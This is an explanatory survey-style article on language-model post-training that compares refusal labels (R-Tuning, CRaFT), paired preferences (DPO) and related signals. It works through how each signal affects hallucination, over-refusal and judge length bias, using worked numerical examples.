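# Refusal labels, preference pairs and binary feedback in language-model post-training: data needs, guarantees and effects on hallucination

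## The four training signals and how false answers are counted

Post-training is the stage of building a large language model that follows pretraining. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then adjust the same network in post-training, using far fewer examples or ratings, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training also changes how often the model states falsehoods as facts, and researchers have designed training data specifically to make this less frequent.

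Four kinds of training signal recur in this research. A refusal label trains the model to decline a question it cannot answer. A paired preference is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Unpaired binary feedback is a single answer marked good or bad. A self-generated preference pair has the form of a paired preference, but the model being trained wrote one or both answers and an automatic score ranks them.

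### From next-token prediction to a reward

Pretraining gives every token the same weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and does not label sentences as true or false. The resulting model continues text, so if it is given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well produce another quiz question.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with target answers and train the model to raise the average log-probability of the target tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT has only positive examples. If the target is "Canberra", training makes that answer more probable, and a wrong answer such as "Sydney" becomes less probable only because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one.

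Other methods score whole answers. The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a number that rates an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those comparisons. They then train the policy to favour answers with a high predicted reward. If a correct answer is available, a simple program can supply the reward instead, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

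The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which this training starts, normally the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the prompts in the dataset and the policy's own answers to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto answers that the reference model rarely gave. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

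In an invented example, the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "Sydney" with 0.4 and "I don't know" with 0.1, and the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the rest. A policy's total is its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. A policy identical to the reference model has no KL penalty and totals 0.5. A policy that always answers Canberra has an expected reward of 1 and a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Its total is 0.93 with β = 0.1, but only 0.31 with β = 1, less than the reference model's 0.5. With β = 1, a policy that answers Canberra with probability 0.8 and each of the others with 0.1 does better than both, with a total of 0.56.

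The penalty is needed because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training comparisons. A policy that drifts far from such answers ends up optimizing a score that is no longer reliable. The penalty also preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. But the formula has no term for truth, which can enter only through the reward. The penalty discourages departures from the reference model's mistakes as strongly as departures from its correct answers. With β = 1, for example, the half-way policy above still gives Sydney as the answer one time in ten.

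Training is offline when the answers were collected beforehand, and on-policy when the current policy generates them during training.

### One question as four records

The question about Australia's capital has a correct answer (Canberra), a plausible wrong answer (Sydney) and an honest abstention ("I don't know"). These three responses are recorded differently under each training signal.

| Signal | Record for "What is the capital of Australia?" | What has to supply it |
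|---|---|---|
| Refusal label | Target answer: "I don't know" | A gold answer, and a test showing that this model gets the question wrong |
| Paired preference | Preferred: "Canberra". Rejected: "Sydney" | A person or a judge model that compares the two |
| Unpaired binary feedback | Answer: "Sydney". Label: bad | A user's thumbs-down, or an automatic true-or-false check |
| Self-generated preference pair | Preferred: "Canberra". Rejected: "Sydney". The model wrote both | The model's own samples, and an automatic checker that ranks them |

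A refusal label is an ordinary SFT record whose target is a refusal. The same stock sentence can serve as every refusal, but making the labels requires gold answers and running the model to find out which questions it fails. A set of refusal labels made for one model can therefore be wrong for another. If the second model already answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, the correct target for it is "Canberra", not a refusal.

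Three answers allow three preference pairs. Preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney" teaches the model the fact, preferring "I don't know" to "Sydney" teaches it to decline when it would otherwise give a wrong answer, and preferring "Canberra" to "I don't know" teaches it to answer. Which pairs a dataset contains depends on which answers were sampled and what the annotator values. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use this same question to warn that annotators may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, Australia's "largest and most iconic city", to a bare "Canberra".

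Unpaired feedback is the easiest to gather, because a user who sees one answer can rate it by pressing one button. But an honest "I don't know" is hard to label as good or bad. A fact-checker has no reason to mark it bad, because it contains no false statement, while a user who wanted the name of a city has good reason to press thumbs-down. The dataset's designer has to decide which judgment the label should follow.

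A self-generated pair needs no human rater, but the model must produce answers of unequal quality. If every sample is "Sydney", the checker has nothing to rank. The checker is also harder to build for some prompts than for others. It can compare an answer about a capital with a gold answer, but a page-long biography has none, so the checker must search for evidence. The model also writes the candidates in the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, where people compare answers sampled from the SFT model. Self-generated pairs differ in that the ranking is automatic.

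The four signals use three data formats. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for the training library TRL, lists a prompt with a completion, a prompt with a chosen and a rejected completion, and a prompt with one completion and a true-or-false label. The library can split a pair into two labelled answers, or keep only the chosen answer as an SFT target. It doesn't convert single labels to pairs, because a bad mark on "Sydney" comes with no second answer to compare. Splitting a pair changes its meaning. A rater who preferred "Sydney" to "Melbourne" judged only which was better, but the split labels "Sydney" as a good answer.

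### Scoring short answers

For all the methods here, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and separates intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Miscounting the letters in a word from the prompt is intrinsic, while naming Sydney as Australia's capital is extrinsic. Abstention means declining to answer, and over-refusal means abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly.

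The most common scheme for short questions comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A second language model grades each reply against the reference answer. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge, and not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. For example, "Sydney, I think, but I'm not sure" is incorrect, and "please look that up" is not attempted. The question writers kept only questions on which at least one of four OpenAI model replies was wrong, so SimpleQA error rates are for deliberately hard questions.

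Suppose two hypothetical models each receive the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B declines 50 and gets 30 right and 20 wrong.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right ÷ all questions | 40% | 30% | A |
| Accuracy on attempted questions: right ÷ (right + wrong) | 40% | 60% | B |
| F-score: harmonic mean of those two | 40% | 40% | tie |
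| Wrong ÷ all questions | 60% | 20% | B |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 60% | 40% | B |
| Wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 29% | B |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −20 | +10 | B |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B leads by twenty points on accuracy over attempted questions. The F-score, which Wei and colleagues proposed as a single summary of the two measures, is the same for both models. Model A gives ten more right answers than Model B, but also forty more false ones. Accuracy counts those false answers the same as refusals, which is why, as Kalai and colleagues argue, tests that grade only right or wrong reward guessing.

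Each of the three "wrong" rows has been used as a hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, equates the rate with wrong answers over all questions. The breadth score in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, leaves abstentions out of the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by all the questions the model failed to get right, so its rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the answer. (It also has a grade for partly correct answers, which the invented models never receive.) Model B's rate is 20%, 40% or 29% under these three definitions, even though its replies are the same, so a hallucination rate without its denominator is close to useless for comparing studies.

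Some hallucination rates are based on graded scores rather than counts of right and wrong answers. Chaduvula and colleagues had a judge model score each reply from 0 to 10 for factual reliability and counted every reply below 5 as a hallucination.

Real models can differ as sharply as the invented ones. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but the newer one is right on 46% of the questions it attempts, compared with 24% for the older one. With the denominator Jackson and colleagues use, the hallucination rate is 33% for the newer model and 99% for the older one.

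Combining these results into a single score requires choosing a penalty for false answers. Wei and colleagues suggest 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong one. Model A then scores 40 − 60p and Model B 30 − 20p, so Model B scores higher when p exceeds 0.25, that is, when a false answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Jackson and colleagues set p = 1 for their Omniscience Index, which gives the last row of the table. They note as a weakness that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, most of which scored below zero.

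None of these scores measures over-refusal. If Model B is Model A after refusal training, with its remaining answers unchanged, then the 50 questions it declined must consist of 40 that Model A answered incorrectly and 10 that Model A answered correctly. Those 10 are over-refusals, and they make up a fifth of the refusals and a quarter of the questions Model A answered correctly. A researcher can identify them only by checking Model A's replies, so a study that reports only the trained model's right, wrong and declined counts leaves them out.

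### Scoring long answers

A paragraph about Canberra may contain twenty statements, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole paragraph cannot describe it accurately. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and measured the share supported by a chosen source. They tested this on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even a single sentence can be too large to grade as simply true or false.

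FActScore measures factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports, and it excludes abstentions. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biography prompts and scored 58.3% on the rest. If each refusal had counted as zero, it would have scored 50.0%. FActScore also does not reward completeness, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining too often.

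Two later metrics are meant to close that gap and to work beyond biographies. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extracts claims, rewrites vague references such as "he" so that each claim stands alone, drops claims that seem irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that this procedure still extracted opinions and trivia, such as the claim that 3.2 is a number. Its own metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could in principle confirm. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it needs no rewriting step, and then compares each claim with up to ten search results.

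SAFE and VeriScore share a formula. Let T be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Then:

- precision P = S / T
- recall R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used K = 20 for biographies. At that K, a biography with 25 claims, 15 of them supported (T = 25, S = 15), has a precision of 15/25 = 0.60, a recall of 15/20 = 0.75 and an F1@20 of 0.67. A biography with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1@20 is 0.40. One with 50 claims, 25 of them supported, has a precision of 0.50 and full recall, so its F1@20 is also 0.67. It ties with the first biography despite having 25 unsupported claims rather than 10, because under F1@K, extra correct detail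 can offset extra errors. This may or may not suit the reader of a biography.

K is a convention that varies between papers, so scores computed with different values of K are not comparable. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in a given domain, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of calibrated long-form writing, sets it to the median number of supported claims. Other work fixes K at 100, which lowers the 25-claim biography's score from 0.67 to 0.24.

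A reply of "I don't know" scores 0 under F1@K because it has no supported claims, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. FActScore skips such replies. A method that teaches a model to decline can therefore do well on one long-answer metric, FActScore, and poorly on another, F1@K.

A claim can also be unsupported without being false. When annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the unsettled claims as unsupported, so low precision means only that the checker found no support for many of the claims. Amatya and colleagues found that the result depends on where the checker searches and which model judges the claims.

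### Scoring helpfulness, and the pull of length

A model that declines everything never hallucinates, so factuality studies usually measure helpfulness too. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this type, the evaluated model and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model estimates the probability that the evaluated model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%. Definitions of win rate also vary. Chaduvula and colleagues divide wins by wins plus losses, so 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties give 67%, whereas counting each tie as half a win would give 60%.

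Judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model to be as concise as possible, then to give as much detail as possible, and compared both sets of answers with its ordinary ones. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones. To correct for length, they fit a regression to the judge's choices with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and calculated the win rate. This narrowed the gap, to 41.9% for the concise answers and 51.6% for the detailed ones. The rankings also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

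Length control does not remove the effect entirely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. Newer judges also favor longer answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judge models compare summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, though winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When all summaries had to keep to a fixed length, the figure fell to 57%. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge.

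This preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, since a longer answer can cover more of what the user asked, and human raters lean the same way. It is harder to show that judge models favor length more than quality justifies. The best evidence comes from *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models. When human annotators called two responses equal and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

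Judges' preference for longer answers complicates the evaluation of factuality training. Min and colleagues found that claims towards the end of a biography are less accurate than those at the start. A model that learns to stop early therefore gains precision but loses some of the length that judges reward. A drop in the plain win rate after such training doesn't show whether the answers became less useful or only shorter.

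## Refusal labels: R-Tuning

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning pairs every training question with an answer, whether or not the model learned that answer in pretraining. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) argues that this teaches the model to guess, because it is trained to produce answers it has no basis for, and training never includes "I don't know" as a correct response. The proposed method identifies the training questions the model gets wrong and adds an expression of doubt to those.

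### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The claim about guessing was a conjecture at the time. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short questions about Wikidata facts, such as where a place is located. To measure what the model knew, they first put each question to it in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A question counted as Unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of the questions) and as HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right in every prompt (24%), with the rest in between.

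They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others, so stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data avoided nearly all the damage. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole dataset, and the more Unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did on new questions. A linear fit to the results gave

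accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

where K and U are the known and Unknown examples learned so far, each as a share of the dataset. The fit explains 86% of the variation. If half the dataset is Unknown, learning all of that half costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, and the measured accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. A model trained only on Unknown questions answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early-stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from that data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies with similar results for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

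Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a fine-tuned model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They hypothesised that training on unfamiliar questions teaches the model a "blind guess", the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples. In SFT, this distribution is how often each answer occurs among those examples. They tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. When the correct options for the unfamiliar training examples were half B and half C, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the test questions became less familiar.

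An experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, compared three sets of labels. A model trained only on gold answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions declined more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it declined did not depend on familiarity. So refusal labels need to go on the questions that the particular model being trained cannot answer. Careful placement may matter less if other training follows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used R-Tuning labels to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning on medical questions, and did not get the expected advantage over randomly placed refusals.

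Later work complicates the guessing account. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed level when the training data held only known facts. They then taught the model invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random identifiers. Facts about realistic names caused a lot of forgetting. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about Milan. Facts about random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million of them. The kind of name should make no difference if SFT did its harm by teaching a habit of guessing.

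Interference between similar facts therefore explains much of the damage to existing knowledge. It doesn't explain how a model responds to questions it could never answer, where the experiments by Kang and colleagues still support the guessing account. The two problems also have different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of existing knowledge to about 2 points with a penalty that keeps the model's output close to an earlier snapshot's, but this doesn't teach the model to decline questions.

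Refusal labels can prevent many more wrong answers than right ones. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown half of their data with "I don't know", accuracy on attempted questions was 61.8% both at the early stop and after 50 passes. At the early stop, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions. It got about 36 right and 22 wrong per 100 test questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong under ordinary SFT.

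### Building the labels

R-Tuning first asks the pretrained model each training question once. If the output contains the gold answer, the question goes into the certain set; otherwise it goes into the uncertain set. Zhang and colleagues then write the training targets in one of two ways. In padding, their main method, they keep the gold answer for every question and add a prompt about whether the model is sure of its answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In replacement, they swap the gold answers in the uncertain set for one of 16 stock phrases of doubt.

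| The model's answer before training | Padding target | Replacement target |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (right) | "Canberra", then "I am sure" | "Canberra" |
| "Sydney" (wrong) | "Canberra", then "I am unsure" | "It is not known" |

Training uses the ordinary SFT cross-entropy loss, computed only on the tokens of the answer and the expression of certainty. After training with padding, the model first answers a question. It then receives the sentence about being sure and the words "I am", and the probability it gives to "sure" becomes part of a confidence score. A developer can set a threshold for that score and have the system withhold answers that fall below it. Replacement doesn't give developers this choice, because the model outputs either an answer or a refusal.

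Padding still trains the model on answers it does not know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. But Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, and by then a model has usually learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

A variant called R-Tuning-U sorts the questions without checking any answers. It samples ten answers to each question and computes their entropy,

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

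where p(a) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer a. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Then u = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", so the label for the question with 0.80 depends on how the model did on all the others. A model that knew nine questions in ten would still see half of them marked as unsure. A model that answered "Sydney" all ten times would have an entropy of 0, and its target would be "Canberra", then "I am sure".

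R-Tuning therefore needs either gold answers or repeated samples to sort the questions. With padding, even R-Tuning-U needs gold answers as targets. The datasets can be small. Zhang and colleagues used 5,575 questions from ParaRel, a collection of facts about people, places and organisations, and 2,448 from MMLU. But the labels fit only the model that produced them. On ParaRel test questions from the same subject areas as the training questions, the smallest pretrained model answered 36.2% correctly and the largest 41.5%, so at least one question in twenty would need a different label for the largest model than for the smallest.

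### Effects on false answers

Zhang and colleagues compared padding with ordinary SFT by average precision (AP), which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To calculate AP, rank all answers from most to least confident, find the share of right answers up to and including each right answer, and average those shares. With two right and two wrong answers, AP is 1.00 if both right ones come first, 0.83 if they alternate starting with a right one, and 0.42 if both wrong ones come first. The scores below are in percent. "Familiar" means test questions from the same subject areas as the training data, and "new" means questions from other areas.

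| Test | Model | Ordinary SFT | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar | OpenLLaMA-3B | 92.89 | 93.23 | 93.33 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 93.32 | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 94.00 | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| ParaRel, new | OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.42 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 78.08 | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 64.12 | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU, familiar | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.19 | 24.96 | 24.60 |
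| | LLaMA-7B | 58.16 | 59.05 | 64.69 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 51.93 | 68.87 | 66.00 |
| MMLU, new | OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.08 | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 66.38 | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 67.38 | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary SFT in ten of the twelve comparisons, but in six of those ten by about one point or less. The gains of 10 to 17 points all come from LLaMA-13B. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves with scale, although part of the gap arises because ordinary SFT did worse on the 13B model than on the 7B model in two of the four tests. The smallest model scored lower with R-Tuning on MMLU, but this means little because its accuracy there was close to chance. On new ParaRel areas, ordinary SFT ranked LLaMA-7B's answers better, scoring 78.08 against R-Tuning's 74.61. This result is harder to dismiss because the model could answer many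 of the questions, which covered subjects outside its training data. R-Tuning-U came closer to ordinary SFT but still scored lower.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that AP does not show how many questions a model declines. With the replacement variant, LLaMA-7B attempted 44.1% of the questions in familiar ParaRel areas and got 86.0% of those right, while with ordinary SFT it got 63.7% of all questions right. Per 100 questions, that is 38 right and 6 wrong with refusal labels, against 64 right and 36 wrong without. On familiar MMLU subjects, LLaMA-7B with the replacement variant attempted fewer than one question in ten.

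Zhang and colleagues also tested models on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives. Across three question sets and three model sizes, models trained with R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the questions, while those trained with ordinary SFT declined 1% to 35%. However, every question in this test is unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

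### Why refusal-trained models decline too much

Zhu and colleagues propose two causes of such over-refusal. They cite earlier experiments in which refusal training cut the share of correct answers from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

The first conflict, called static, arises when questions with similar internal representations get opposite labels. Suppose a model cannot distinguish ten questions and answered four of them correctly in the initial test, so the other six get "I don't know" as their target. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives refusal a probability of 0.6 on all ten. If it always outputs its most probable reply, it declines all ten, including the four it could answer. To find such conflicts, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's representations of questions with opposite labels, and found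 many close pairs in both MMLU and TriviaQA.

Dynamic conflict arises because the labels record what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes that. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly, then retested it. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose for only 12% of the low-scoring questions. Both percentages include even very small rises, so the 69% is not the share of questions that became answerable.

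The ParaRel results point to the same problem. LLaMA-7B answered 37.8% of the familiar-area questions correctly before training and 63.7% after ordinary SFT, which may have taught it new associations or only the expected form of answer. With replacement labels, it answered only 37.9% correctly, because the labels had marked many questions as unknown that it would have learned to answer through ordinary SFT.

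CRaFT, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, selects training questions so as to avoid both conflicts. It does the brief fine-tuning first and drops every low-scoring question on which the model improves. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model's answers are most certain and the unknown ones on which they are least certain. The results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, as right and wrong answers per 100 questions, were:

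| | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| No training, but a prompt allowing "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Refusal labels based on correctness alone | 63.9 / 21.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Training with CRaFT produced fewer wrong answers on MMLU and TriviaQA than training with labels based on correctness alone, but also fewer right ones. On Natural Questions it produced slightly more of both. Across the paper's two models and four test sets, CRaFT produced fewer right answers than the simpler labels in seven of eight cases. This is surprising because CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal. One likely reason is that all the refusal datasets in the study contained four refusals for every ordinary answer.

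The case for CRaFT depends on a score that Zhu and colleagues designed. They multiply wrong answers by the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers, then subtract the result from right answers. For this model on MMLU, the ratio is about 2, so each wrong answer cancels about two right ones, and CRaFT wins by 34.0 to 20.4. If each wrong answer cancels only one right answer, the scores are nearly tied, at 43.7 and 42.3.

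Neither form of refusal training worked well on Natural Questions, which was not used for training. With the simpler labels, the model correctly answered 40.2% of the questions it attempted, the same as before training, when it attempted all of them. Fine-tuning in general was partly responsible, since ordinary SFT on the same data cut correct answers from 40.2% of all questions to 21.0%. Even so, the original model did better when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know".

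Later methods keep the labels but change how developers choose the questions. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects and weights questions by their effect on the model's gradients. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) selects them with a small classifier trained on the model's knowledge boundary. Refusal labels can also interact with other training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models trained first to refuse harmful requests and then with CRaFT lost much of their ability to answer correctly, while models trained in the reverse order kept it.

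### Refusal training and retrieved passages

Many deployed systems search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, so what the model can answer depends on the passages as well as its memory. R-Tuning's labels reflect only memory. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with R-Tuning and measured over-refusal as the share of questions it declined among those it could answer from memory.

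With ten irrelevant passages in the prompt, the untrained model already declined 35.5% of these questions, and R-Tuning raised the figure to 67.8%. Over-refusal rose from zero to 10.5% without passages, and from zero to 6.6% with one useful passage among ten. With irrelevant passages, R-Tuning still improved the overall result from 29.0% to 45.7% when a refusal counted as correct on questions the model could not answer. The trained model declined more questions, both those it could answer and those it could not, but most of its refusals were correct.

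The harm was smaller when the training prompts also contained irrelevant passages and the target was the gold answer if the model could already produce it, or a refusal if not. Over-refusal with irrelevant passages then fell to 27.0%, below the untrained model's rate, and the overall result rose to 62.0%. But this version made poorer use of good passages, scoring 78.7% with one useful passage among ten, against 86.3% for the untrained model.

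### What the loss guarantees

R-Tuning's only guarantee comes from cross-entropy training. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss makes the probability of "I am unsure" match how often that label occurs among training questions that the model represents in the same way. For a new question, the probability depends on which training questions have similar internal representations, and nothing in the loss ensures that questions with similar representations are alike in whether the model can answer them correctly.

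Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that errors caused by a strong but misleading association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, look much like correct recall inside the network. They sorted the false answers of LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model by how much each depended on the subject of the question, which they measured by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and checking how far the prediction changed. Unlike the Chicago error, some errors hardly depended on the subject, as when a model names a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

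Refusal training worked far better on questions about unknown subjects than on questions with misleading associations. Models trained to decline the first kind declined 82% of them in testing, while models trained to decline the second kind declined only 33%. Both sets of models were also trained to keep their correct answers. Misleading associations caused only about one in six of LLaMA-3's errors overall, but such errors were much more common for well-known subjects, which people are more likely to ask about.

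Whether a model declines to answer can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on a mixture of prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions.

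## Paired preferences: Direct Preference Optimization

Unlike a refusal label, which gives the model the exact words to write, a paired preference only marks which of two answers is better. The training method has to turn that comparison into changes in probability. RLHF does this with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces both with one supervised loss on the pairs, and the policy generates no text during training.

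### From comparisons to a loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden reward and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

An answer has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred when its reward equals the other answer's, 73% when its reward is higher by 1 and 88% when it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

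The next step is to find the best policy for a known reward. The KL-penalised RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging the logarithms gives log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is optimal.

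In the earlier example, the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "I don't know" 0.1, and only Canberra has a reward of 1. With β = 1, Canberra's weight becomes 0.5 × e = 1.36 and the other weights stay the same, so they sum to Z = 1.86. Dividing each weight by Z gives the optimal probabilities of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. The objective is log 1.86 = 0.62 for this policy, compared with 0.56 for the policy that gave Canberra 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

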